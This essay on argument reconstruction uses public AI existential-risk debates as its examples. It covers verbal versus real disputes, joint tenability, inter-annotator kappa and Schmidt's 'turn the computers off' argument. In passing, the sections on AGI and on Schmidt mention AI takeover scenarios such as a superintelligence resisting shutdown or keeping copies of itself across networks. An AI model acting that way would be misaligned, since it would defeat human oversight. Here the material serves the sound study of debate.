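# Reconstructing the arguments in AI risk debates to find where participants talk past each other

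## AI risk debates on record and the basic terms

Argument reconstruction means restating what someone said as explicit premises and a conclusion, with the links between them. It belongs to informal logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes as a logic for explaining, assessing and teaching the arguments people use for practical purposes. In public debates about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, reconstruction helps an observer find where two people disagree, or discover that they were never discussing the same question.

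Take an invented exchange. On a panel, Ana says that AI could end humanity. Ben replies that today's chatbots cannot plan.

Ben may be denying Ana's claim. Perhaps he thinks that the inability to plan is fundamental, that later systems will share it, and that a machine unable to plan could never threaten the whole species. He may instead have changed the subject. Ana spoke about what AI could do at some point, so a remark about present products doesn't contradict her, and both could be right. Or he may have taken Ana to mean that the chatbots now on sale are about to kill everyone. She doesn't believe that, so his reply would refute a claim she didn't make. His four words fit all three readings. Whether they are true is a separate question from whether they are relevant to her claim.

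Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* summarises a discussion in MIT Technology Review. One contributor sees no realistic path from present-day capabilities to the death of everyone, while another is more cautious and points to developments that people once dismissed as speculative. Business Today adds that the answer depends heavily on how far into the future one looks. If so, the two contributors may disagree less than they seem to.

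### What the two sides claim

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who think AI poses such a risk generally assume that future systems could radically exceed human cognitive abilities and that these systems' goals might not match human interests. Mediafax's *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea?*, a Romanian report on the debate, sets out both assumptions. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* explains that an AI need not be malicious to pose this risk. The stock example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined system that sacrifices humanity because doing so yields more paperclips.

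Few on this side claim certainty, but many give a probability, known as p(doom). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said the risk of extinction within the next decade may be more than 10 per cent, Mediafax reports. In an older survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), which Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* summarises, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

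Sceptics rarely say that AI is harmless. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He still takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and thinks they should be met with careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese report on his open letter of September 2026. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objects that the scenarios often treat people as passive onlookers waiting to lose control, according to Reporter.gr's *Έτσι θα τελειώσει ο κόσμος;*. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND complains that some predictions rest on so many untestable assumptions that the discussion looks more like faith than empirical inquiry. RAND's own analysis fits neither camp neatly. Mediafax reports that, in the scenarios RAND examined,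 it judged complete extinction through nuclear weapons infeasible but could not rule out extinction through biotechnology or deliberate changes to the atmosphere.

A different kind of objection concerns where the fear comes from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball presents the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed. That may be a good reason to distrust the people telling the story, but it does not by itself make either of the two assumptions false. An analyst who treats this objection as a denial of the risk has misread it.

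Figures need the same care. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030, according to Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*. Someone could consistently accept both that and Hubinger's 10 per cent by placing all of the danger after 2030, so the two figures alone do not show that Huang and Hubinger disagree. They very probably do, because Huang also calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense".

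### Kinds of record

Reconstruction works on what survives of an exchange, and AI risk debates survive in quite different forms.

A staged debate usually has a motion. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked whether to ban the development of artificial superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the ban, and Ball, a policy analyst, argued against it. Because the question is in writing and the sides are named, an analyst can compare each turn with the motion. But arguing against this motion reveals little about a debater's view of the risk, because the motion is about policy and a person can think the risk is high and still believe that a ban would make things worse.

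The recording preserves the order of turns and the interruptions, but the debaters had to compose most of what they said on the spot, with little time to think. The running order in PodRocket's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* lists less than six minutes of prepared opening statements in total, followed by more than eighty minutes of live discussion before the closing statements.

Debate formats also put pressure on participants. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recounts that the organisers of the 2023 Munk Debate on AI had the audience vote before and after. At a conference in June 2026, Shapira defended a three-part case for doom against one challenger at a time while the audience voted on when to replace the challenger. A challenger who fell silent there may have been voted out, so the silence is not evidence of a concession.

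Guests on long podcast interviews have room to explain their reasons, but the explanations are often scattered through the conversation. Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* is a conversation of just over an hour with Alex Turner, an alignment researcher. The chapter on Turner's probability of doom begins at minute 19, and the chapter on his disagreements with a well-known list of reasons for pessimism begins at minute 49. To reconstruct the reasoning behind the 25 per cent, a reader has to draw on both chapters and decide which statements belong together. The time stamps make the statements easy to find, but their sources are harder to identify because the episode notes list the links in one block without matching them to the statements they support.

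Transcripts record interruptions imperfectly. In Shapira's *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, a sentence by the guest Steven Balik about the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky breaks off with a dash after "I think". A reader can tell that the sentence stopped, but not whether Shapira talked over Balik or Balik stopped on his own. The recording might make that clear, but the rest of the claim is missing either way.

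Written dialogues reverse most of this. Pinker declined a live debate with the blogger Scott Alexander and published his arguments as an open letter. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker's first argument and answers directly beneath it, so readers can see which claim he is answering. Both men had time to think and could link to their evidence, which also lets readers check one side's account of the other. Alexander accuses Pinker of having found further gains in AI implausible at every stage, and cites as one example his 2023 remark, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Because Alexander quotes the remark, readers can see that Pinker was doubting exponential improvement, which is a weaker claim than doubting any improvement.

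The reader of a letter can't interrupt to ask "do you mean today's systems or all systems?", so a misunderstanding in the first paragraph can last until the end. Letters can also lose material when people copy them as plain text. Alexander, for example, shows Pinker's statements from 2019 and 2022 as images, which a plain-text copy leaves out.

Social media threads are the hardest to use. They keep the time of each post and can link to the post under dispute, but they branch, and the participants control what others see. Shapira's *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F**king Stupid”* describes a thread of late October 2026 with Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch for the WannaCry ransomware. By Shapira's account, Hutchins posted a screenshot of Shapira's post together with a line, in quotation marks, that Shapira had never written. Shapira corrected him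 and explained his reasons, and Hutchins then blocked him and hid his last reply. If his account is accurate, a later reader could easily see the false quotation but miss part of Shapira's answer, and would then reconstruct a position that Shapira does not hold.

### Premises, conclusions, support and attack

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes argumentation from argument, which everyday English conflates. Argumentation is the activity of exchanging reasons to defend or challenge a position. An argument is the product of that activity, a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support for another part, the conclusion. This support comes in degrees. If the premises of a deductively valid argument are true, its conclusion must also be true. In most arguments about the future, the premises at best make the conclusion more probable.

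An implicit premise is a claim that an argument needs but the speaker did not state. In *Why They Disagree*, a study of the Lex Fridman podcast, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reconstruct an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that has one. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. One of his stated premises is that such a guarantee would amount to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. This supports the conclusion only if nobody can do that, so Koçak and colleagues add the implicit premise that no complex software system has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy would probably accept this addition.

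Ben's remark needs more help. If he meant it as an argument against Ana, it would look something like this:

1. Today's chatbots cannot plan. (stated)
2. No AI system that people build later will be able to plan either. (implicit)
3. An AI system that cannot plan cannot end humanity. (implicit)
4. So AI could not end humanity. (conclusion)

The steps are valid, but the argument depends almost entirely on the two claims that Ben never made. Such claims do occur in the real debate. Pinker's first argument, as Alexander quotes it, is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Because this claim covers every possible system, someone who holds it has at least the start of an argument from the limits of present systems to the limits of future ones, which Ben has given no sign of having.

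A claim attacks an argument when it counts against a premise, the conclusion, or the step between them. Someone could attack premise 2 by pointing to the progress of recent models, and premise 3 by pointing to a scenario in which the planning could come from humans. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes such a scenario from RAND, in which people use AI to help create a new pathogen and then carry out the attack themselves.

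One claim can support or attack another even if the people who made them never met. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophe, said on a separate episode of the same podcast that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. This claim attacks Yampolskiy's premise that existential failures, unlike ordinary security failures, allow no second chance. But LeCun was not replying to Yampolskiy, so it would be unfair to fault him for ignoring the rest of Yampolskiy's case.

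### Three outcomes to tell apart

With these terms, the readings of Ben's remark become outcomes that an analyst can look for in any exchange.

- **Real disagreement:** the two sides make claims about the same proposition that cannot both be true. Ben says no future system will be able to plan, and Ana says some will.
- **Non-responsive reply:** a speaker presents a turn as an answer, but it leaves the question or claim before it unaddressed. Ben talks about current products and has no view about later ones.
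- **Misattributed position:** a speaker ascribes to a person or camp a view that they do not hold in that form. Ben believes that Ana fears the chatbots of today.

A single exchange can contain a misattribution, a non-responsive reply and a disagreement. If Ben misattributes a view to Ana and refutes it, he has probably left her actual claim unanswered, and the two may still disagree about future systems. An analyst therefore can't tell from a non-responsive reply alone whether the speakers' views conflict. An analyst can identify a non-responsive reply by comparing it with the previous turn, but establishing misattribution requires a record of what the other person actually holds, which may lie well outside the exchange.

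### Agreement between analysts

Since the same words can bear several readings, one analyst's label is weak evidence. A common check is to have two people label the same passages independently and measure their inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would still coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

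Here "observed" is the share of passages on which the analysts agree, and "chance" is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the analysts agree on every passage, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two analysts read 100 replies from AI risk debates and mark each one responsive or non-responsive. They agree on 80, and each calls 70 per cent responsive. Both would say "responsive" by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and "non-responsive" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

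The two analysts agreed that 60 replies were responsive and 20 were non-responsive, which gives the 80 per cent agreement. Each also flagged as non-responsive 10 replies that the other did not. So 40 replies were flagged by at least one analyst, and only half of those were flagged by both. For finding replies that miss the point, that is much less reassuring than the 80 per cent figure.

Kappa would be even lower, about −0.11, if each analyst had called 90 per cent of the replies responsive and they still agreed on 80 per cent, because chance agreement would then be 0.82. Both analysts would have called 80 of the 100 replies responsive, and each would have flagged 10 that the other did not, with no flagged replies in common.

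Researchers have not agreed on how high kappa must be to be good enough. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed calling 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but they offered no evidence for the boundaries, and kappa also depends on how common each label is. Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. For example, two analysts who assume that sceptics dodge the question will both mark Ben's reply non-responsive, without asking him what he thinks about the next generation of systems.

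## Real disagreement, verbal dispute and disagreement that is only apparent

Two people really disagree when they hold incompatible attitudes to the same proposition. A proposition is the claim a sentence makes, not the words in it. Ana and Ben's opposite beliefs about future systems would be an example.

People can disagree in their plans and preferences as well as their beliefs. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) say in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that two people disagree only if one accepts something whose demands are rationally incompatible with the demands of something the other accepts. What they accept may be a proposition, a plan or a preference. Someone who wants their country to halt AI development therefore disagrees with someone who wants the same country to speed it up, even if they share every belief about the technology. Disagreement in this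 sense is a state, so two people can disagree without ever having spoken to each other. Plunkett and Sundell give the example of David Lewis and Hegel, philosophers born more than 150 years apart who disagreed about philosophical method.

People can also disagree in their degrees of belief. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, they disagree, even though neither is certain whether it will happen. Nobody can coherently hold both estimates.

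### The joint-tenability test

The joint-tenability test asks whether one person could consistently hold both claims. If so, the claims do not conflict. Koçak and colleagues had language models apply a version of it to optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from the Lex Fridman podcast. Done by hand, it goes roughly like this:

1. Write out both claims in full, including which systems they cover, over what period, with what probability and under what conditions.
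2. Imagine one person asserting both, and ask whether she would contradict herself. It doesn't matter whether anybody does hold both, or whether holding both would be unusual.
3. If she would contradict herself, say how. One claim may deny the other outright, or the two may give opposite answers to the same question. One may also take for granted something the other denies, as when one speaker says that the safeguards on superintelligence will fail and another says that there will never be a superintelligence.
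4. If she would not, record that these two claims do not conflict, and move on to the speakers' other claims.

Many apparent disagreements end at step 4. "AI will speed up medical research" and "AI will make cyberattacks worse" are about different effects. "AI could end humanity" and "AI could turn out harmless" both state possibilities, and someone who is unsure will accept both. "It will go well if the companies cooperate" is compatible with "it will go badly if they race".

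Koçak and colleagues found that 82.0 per cent of the opposed pairs on existential risk were in conflict, against only 25.7 per cent of the pairs on what AI does to human relationships. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" therefore indicate conflict fairly well on existential risk but poorly on relationships. A single remark can also be both optimistic and pessimistic. The roboticist Sergey Levine said that current risks have more to do with unreliable systems and human misuse than with overly capable systems. Koçak and colleagues count this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

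The result depends heavily on what the analyst writes down in step 1, and literal wording can mislead. Plunkett and Sundell imagine one speaker saying that a helium nucleus contains one proton and another replying that it contains two. On a common account of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true and one person could hold both. The speakers still disagree, because each is communicating an exact number. Similarly, "There is a 1 per cent chance of extinction" is compatible with a 10 per cent chance if it is read as "at least 1 per cent", but the speaker probably didn't mean that. The analyst should test what the speakers communicated, even where that differs from the literal sentences.

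### Verbal disputes and pseudo-agreement

Speakers can also agree while their sentences contradict each other. In William James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left. The people arguing all know how the man and the squirrel moved.

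In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. If the disagreement about meaning explains only part of the dispute, the dispute is partly verbal. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. Two other people might argue about the same squirrel sentence because one of them thinks the animal was a mouse, and their dispute would be about the animal.

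The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess also examined the reverse case, in which people only appear to agree. Naess (2005), in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, describes a person, P, who uses a sentence to convey a proposition to another person, Q. Q answers "certainly", and sincerely accepts the proposition he believes P is trying to convey. If P had a different proposition in mind, Q's answer doesn't show whether Q accepts that one. This is pseudo-agreement if Q would in fact reject it. In pseudo-disagreement, Q rejects a proposition that P never put forward and might well accept the one P meant. Naess did not think people could avoid these problems by using perfectly clear propositions, because every clarification consists of more words, which may be precise enough for one pair of speakers and too vague for another. Naess (2005), in *Agreement and Disagreement*, warned students that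 the material would probably seem trivial, but still wanted them to practise avoiding misunderstandings.

People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers offers a method that doesn't require definitions:

1. Bar the contested word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without that word about which the parties still disagree, and whose settlement would settle the original dispute.
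3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably wholly verbal.

Suppose two philosophers disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. If they restate their positions without the words "free will", they may find that they disagree about whether people in a deterministic world are morally responsible for what they do, in which case the disagreement is real. When people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything they still disagree about, except how astronomers should use the word.

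### "AI is an existential threat"

Carla puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 1 per cent, and David puts it at 10 per cent. Suppose each accepts the sentence "AI is an existential threat" whenever their own probability reaches their own threshold for applying the word "threat".

| Carla's threshold | David's threshold | Carla (1 per cent) | David (10 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
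| 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent | accepts | accepts |
| 5 per cent | 20 per cent | rejects | rejects |
| 0.5 per cent | 20 per cent | accepts | rejects |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | rejects | accepts |

When Carla and David both accept the sentence or both reject it, their agreement is pseudo-agreement. David's "yes" means that the chance is at least 5 per cent, which Carla denies. When Carla accepts the sentence and David rejects it, David denies the threat even though he thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely as Carla does. Their answers reflect the difference in their probabilities only in the last row, where they share a threshold.

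If someone bars the word "threat" and asks for a number, Carla says 1 per cent and David says 10, so they really disagree in every row. But in the third row that disagreement doesn't cause the dispute about the sentence. If David persuaded Carla that the chance was 10 per cent, she would still accept the sentence and he would still reject it. Their dispute about the sentence is therefore verbal. A vote on the sentence would not show this, or that David, who rejects it, thinks the chance is higher than Carla does.

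The example assumes that both probabilities cover the same period.

### Arguing about how to use a word

Now suppose that Carla and David both put the chance at 10 per cent, but Carla's threshold is 5 per cent and David's is 20. They agree about the risk but still argue about the sentence.

Plunkett and Sundell argue that two people can really disagree even when each says something true. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all, although they agree about how it tastes. Each says something true by their own threshold for "spicy". But in a kitchen, calling a dish spicy affects whether anyone adds more spice, so the two cooks have a reason to care where the threshold lies. Oscar thinks they should use the word in a way that covers this chili, and Callie thinks they shouldn't. One person couldn't consistently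 hold both views, so the cooks really disagree, though only about what to call the chili. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation.

They distinguish it from disputes about how people actually use a word. A newcomer can find out what counts as tall in a country by asking around. A survey of how people use "existential threat" would not settle whether governments should reserve the phrase for risks above 20 per cent. If the label brings research money or emergency powers, Carla and David have as much reason to argue about it as the cooks do about "spicy".

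Chalmers largely accepts this. He regards questions about what a word ought to mean as substantive, and notes that it can matter a great deal whether a community counts an act as "torture" or "terrorism". His method is still useful to Carla and David, because once they stop saying "threat" they may discover that they disagree about whether a 10 per cent risk justifies emergency measures, which would be worth arguing about directly.

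An analyst also shouldn't assume that every dispute about values is a negotiation over how to use a word. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values.

### "Control", "intelligence" and "AGI"

LeCun and Yampolskiy appear to disagree about whether people can control advanced AI. LeCun expects engineers to build guardrails such as "obey humans" into AI systems and improve them step by step, as they did with turbojets over decades. Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A person could agree with both if LeCun uses "control" to mean that engineers can keep finding and fixing faults as systems improve, and Yampolskiy uses it to mean a proof that the system will never escape. Engineers maintain the first kind of control over aircraft without proof that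 the aircraft will never fail.

Koçak and colleagues list, among other conflicts between the two arguments, a factual one between LeCun's premise that AI systems can include explicit guardrails and Yampolskiy's premise that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it. As worded, the two premises pass the joint-tenability test, so this conflict looks at least partly verbal. A better candidate for a real disagreement is whether people could stop a serious failure before it became irreversible, since that question can be stated without the word "control". LeCun thinks that well-behaved AI systems could help against rogue ones, while Yampolskiy stresses that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

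The dispute over "intelligence" is about causes, and a better choice of words wouldn't end it. Pinker's complaint that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate sounds like an accusation of ambiguity. Suppose we replace "intelligence" with "the ability to find effective means to a goal". The paperclip maximizer has that ability and no wish to dominate anyone. The remaining question is whether a system that was very good at finding means would take resources away from people, whatever its goal was. Many people who fear catastrophe think it would. LeCun argues that the drive to dominate comes from the evolution of social species and that engineers have little incentive to build it in.

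For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the contested term with numbered ones. Suppose one person says artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, and another says it is decades away. Let AGI₁ be a system that can do most of the office work a skilled person does in a day, and AGI₂ one that can do every human job without help. The two people may agree that AGI₁ is here and that AGI₂ is a long way off. If they also agree about what each kind of system could do and how dangerous it would be, they have little left to argue about unless something practical depends on the name, such as a contract that ends when a company achieves AGI.

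They may still disagree, since one may think that AGI₁ is enough for people to lose control and the other that only AGI₂ would be. Chalmers recommends asking which roles a contested thing is supposed to play, and then which candidate can play them. For AGI, that means asking which systems could replace AI researchers, resist being shut down or justify a new law. A system might be able to replace AI researchers but not resist being shut down.

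### Five kinds of disagreement and what could move them

Once a disagreement is shown to be real, it helps to know what it is about. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types, and two people can disagree over a premise of any type. The examples in the table come from podcast episodes with LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman.

| Kind | What the claim does | Example | What could move it |
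|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Says what is or was the case | Language models give no meaningful help with bioweapons beyond search engines and libraries (LeCun) | Collecting data |
| Forecast | Says what will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | Evidence that accumulates over time |
| Cause | Says what leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AI systems (LeCun) | Research and critical tests |
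| Definition | Says what a term covers | Claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, not science (Andreessen) | Translating between usages |
| Value | Says what is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI (Huberman) | Reframing or negotiation |

The last column is a simplification. Tests can show whether a language model helps people develop bioweapons, but a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Evidence can change forecasts, but the evidence that would settle a forecast of extinction would come too late to use, so the parties would have to find earlier events on which their predictions also differ. Experiments on present systems can test a causal claim, but the argument may then shift to whether the results apply to more capable systems.

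Some disputes don't fit the scheme well. Vermeer objects that predictions of catastrophe rest on untestable assumptions. This objection is about what would justify believing the predictions, and new data may not persuade someone who doubts that the data are relevant. Koçak and colleagues class disputes about the grounds for a belief as disagreements of value, but acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for them.

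Sorting disagreements by type is most useful when people agree about a risk and differ about policy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman doesn't think the transition is a cause for concern, while Dalio wants society to treat it as an emergency. Koçak and colleagues trace the split to four points. Two are causal disagreements that economic evidence could narrow, about whether the gains will be widely shared or concentrated and whether the job losses will correct themselves without new policy. The other two are disagreements about values that economic data alone won't settle. They concern whether the transition is desirable given its harm to social stability, and whether something that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms.

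The same applies to existential risk. Someone can consistently believe both that the risk is 10 per cent and that a ban would be a mistake. The analyst finds a conflict only when comparing "governments should ban it" with "governments should not ban it".

In the podcast data, disputes about existential risk seem rarely to rest on definitions. Definitions made up roughly 4 per cent of the root divergences, meaning those that don't depend on another divergence between the same two arguments. Causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds, and facts and values made up most of the rest. But speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them, and the example of "control" suggests that a difference in meaning can be mistaken for a disagreement about facts.

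### Can charity dissolve every dispute?

A charitable reader tries to interpret people so that what they say makes sense. Taken too far, this could explain away real disagreements, because a reader can invent meanings that make almost any two speakers both right. For example, Huang's "zero chance" could mean "too small a chance to plan for", and then he would not disagree with someone who puts the risk at one in a million.

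In the philosopher Eli Hirsch's test for verbal disputes, as Chalmers reports it, the analyst imagines each speaker in a community where everyone talks as that speaker does. The dispute is verbal if, on the correct interpretation, the two speakers would agree that each speaks the truth in their own language. The result depends heavily on which interpretation counts as correct. Hirsch concludes that many philosophical disputes about what exists are verbal, while Theodore Sider replies that they concern an especially fundamental notion of existence. If specialists can't agree on which disputes are verbal, someone analysing a podcast may well put too many in that category.

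Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute really is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. An analyst who mistook Carla and David's dispute for a verbal one and declared it over would leave them with probabilities that still differed by a factor of ten.

One reply is that showing a dispute is verbal takes more than a possible reading of the words. On Chalmers's account, the difference in meaning has to explain the dispute, so the analyst needs evidence that the speaker uses the word in that sense and that settling its meaning would end the argument. Huang's "complete nonsense" remark makes the generous reading of "zero chance" hard to believe. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal, because philosophers usually choose their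 words with care. The analyst still has to show ambiguity in a stage debate, though it is more likely there because speakers choose their words faster.

A difference in meaning also doesn't prove that the speakers agree, as the two cooks show. Plunkett and Sundell argue in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that a genuine disagreement does not by itself establish that the speakers mean the same thing. So whether LeCun and Yampolskiy use "control" in the same sense and whether they hold incompatible views are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

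Chalmers describes a further limit of his method. A Kantian, who judges actions by duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by results, disagree about which acts are right. If someone bars "right", then "ought", then every other moral word, the two no longer have the words to state their disagreement, but they still disagree. The same could happen to two people debating whether humanity ought to accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction in return for great benefits. Chalmers thinks that such cases are rare. If two people agree about everything else about a vehicle and differ only over whether it is a "car", their dispute is verbal. Disputes over what counts as "AGI" are probably more like this one than like disputes over what we ought to do.

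People who agree about everything AGI₁ and AGI₂ can do may still insist that they disagree about which of them is really AGI. Chalmers replies that nothing important then depends on the answer except the use of the word.

These methods work best when the parties are present, because someone can then ask Carla for a number or forbid David to say "threat". An analyst working from a recording has to search for a passage in which the speaker makes the same point without the contested word. If there is none, the analyst should leave the dispute unclassified.

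## Turning spoken argument into premises and conclusions

The tests for real and verbal disputes start from written-out claims, but people in a debate seldom speak in premises and conclusions. In 2016 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, about a scenario in which AI causes human extinction. Schmidt replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and asked whether they wouldn't "go about turning these computers off". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats his answer as an argument, although it consists of two questions and has no stated conclusion.

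In *Analysing practical argumentation*, Brun and Betz describe four operations for reconstructing an argument from a text. The analyst deletes what doesn't contribute to the argument, reformulates what is unclear, rearranges the premises and conclusion into a standard order, and adds what is missing. Smaller steps help when the text is a transcript.

### From the transcript to an argument and back

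The analyst first divides the transcript into claims that someone could accept or reject separately. Schmidt's questions are rhetorical, so the analyst rewrites each as a claim. The first is that people would notice, and the second is that they would then go about turning the computers off. To "go about" something is to start doing it, so Schmidt didn't quite say that they would succeed.

The analyst next decides what words such as "this" and "these computers" refer to. "This" could mean the extinction itself, which people would certainly notice, though perhaps too late. It could also mean the first signs that an AI was out of control, which would leave more time but be easier to miss. "These computers" could mean one data centre or every machine that holds a copy of the system. The analyst writes the chosen reading into the claim and keeps a note of the other. Where one word has two senses,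 Brun and Betz suggest subscripts, such as "risk₁" for known probabilities and "risk₂" for unwanted outcomes.

Speakers also say things they do not assert. Schmidt went along with the scenario for the sake of argument, so an analyst who listed "an AI will try to wipe us out" among his premises would wrongly present him as believing it. Irony is harder to handle. Pinker once wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the way to deal with it is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues take this as a serious point about human choice. It could equally be mockery of people who imagine such machines, in which case the conclusion it supports is that the scenario is contrived.

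To find the conclusion, Brun and Betz advise summarising the argument in one's own words first. Words like "therefore" and "because" are useful but unreliable, because a sentence is a conclusion only by virtue of its role, just as a sentence is an answer only in relation to a question. Schmidt was responding to a scenario of extinction, so he presumably meant that it wouldn't happen. In standard form, with complete sentences and the same term for the same thing throughout, his argument becomes:

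1. If an AI system began to threaten humanity's survival, people would notice. (stated as a question)
2. If people noticed, they would set about turning the system off. (stated as a question)
3. So AI will not cause human extinction. (implicit conclusion)

This has a gap, since people might try to turn the system off and fail. Brun and Betz suggest starting with the "logical minimum", a premise of the form "if the given premises are true, then the conclusion is true". It always closes the gap, but here it would give no hint of why Schmidt expects people to succeed. Two candidates that do are:

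- People who tried to turn the system off would succeed in time, because no AI system could stop them.
- People who tried to turn the system off would succeed in time, because AI will improve gradually and they will catch each dangerous system while it is still weak.

Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligence could keep copies of itself on many networks. That counts against the first candidate but has little bearing on the second, which is about weaker systems. Someone who expects AI to improve in sudden jumps would attack the second. The analyst's choice between the two therefore determines whether Schmidt and his critics appear to disagree about what a superintelligence could do or about how quickly one will arrive.

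To check validity, the analyst looks for a situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, releases it, and causes an extinction. The system itself never threatened anyone, so all of Schmidt's premises can be true even though AI helped cause the extinction. The analyst can add a premise that excludes this case or narrow the conclusion to AI systems acting on their own. Brun and Betz warn that when an argument still looks invalid, the analyst may be at fault. Schmidt may also have meant only that extinction is improbable, in which case his premises just have to make the conclusion likely.

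Finally, the analyst checks against the text whether the speaker would accept the result. The narrower conclusion suits Schmidt better, because the scenario put to him was about an AI, not terrorists. In 2023 he said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use, and Swoboda and colleagues think he seems to have changed his mind. But he may have changed it less than it appears, because the narrower conclusion from 2016 is consistent with his worry in 2023.

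When a speaker argues from an opponent's position in order to refute it, the unstated premises must be acceptable to the opponent, whether or not the speaker believes them. Brun and Betz discuss the economist John Harsanyi's argument against the maximin principle, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls had defended this rule. Harsanyi imagined a choice between a poor job at home and a good one that required a flight. His argument depends on the unstated premise that having a poor job is much better than dying in a plane crash. Because Harsanyi was arguing from Rawls's position, that premise had to be acceptable to Rawls.

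Analysts rarely finish the steps in a single pass. Narrowing the conclusion may change the best reading of "this", which may change the missing premise. Brun and Betz draw on earlier work in which Brun connects reconstruction with reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of adjusting particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. With a transcript, the analyst revises the reading of the words and the standard form until neither gives a reason to change the other. Two careful analysts may still end up with different reconstructions.

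### Fidelity and charity

Fidelity, which Brun and Betz call accuracy, requires that the analyst can defend a reconstruction by citing the speaker's words and their context. Charity requires the analyst to presume that the argument is a good one, and so to choose the reading that makes the better argument when two fit the words equally well. The two principles conflict over missing premises, because adding a premise may strengthen the argument but takes it further from what the speaker said.

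*A Dialogic Exercise*, a chapter by the philosopher Trudy Govier, presents the choice as a conversation between Charmides and Lysis. Charmides wants the best case for a conclusion, so he is willing to add evidence and inferences that the arguer never offered. Many people now call this "steelmanning". Lysis wants to know how well the arguer's own premises support the arguer's conclusion, and he considers what the arguer probably knew and believed. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier supports a moderate principle of charity and notes that textbooks usually recommend a strong one.

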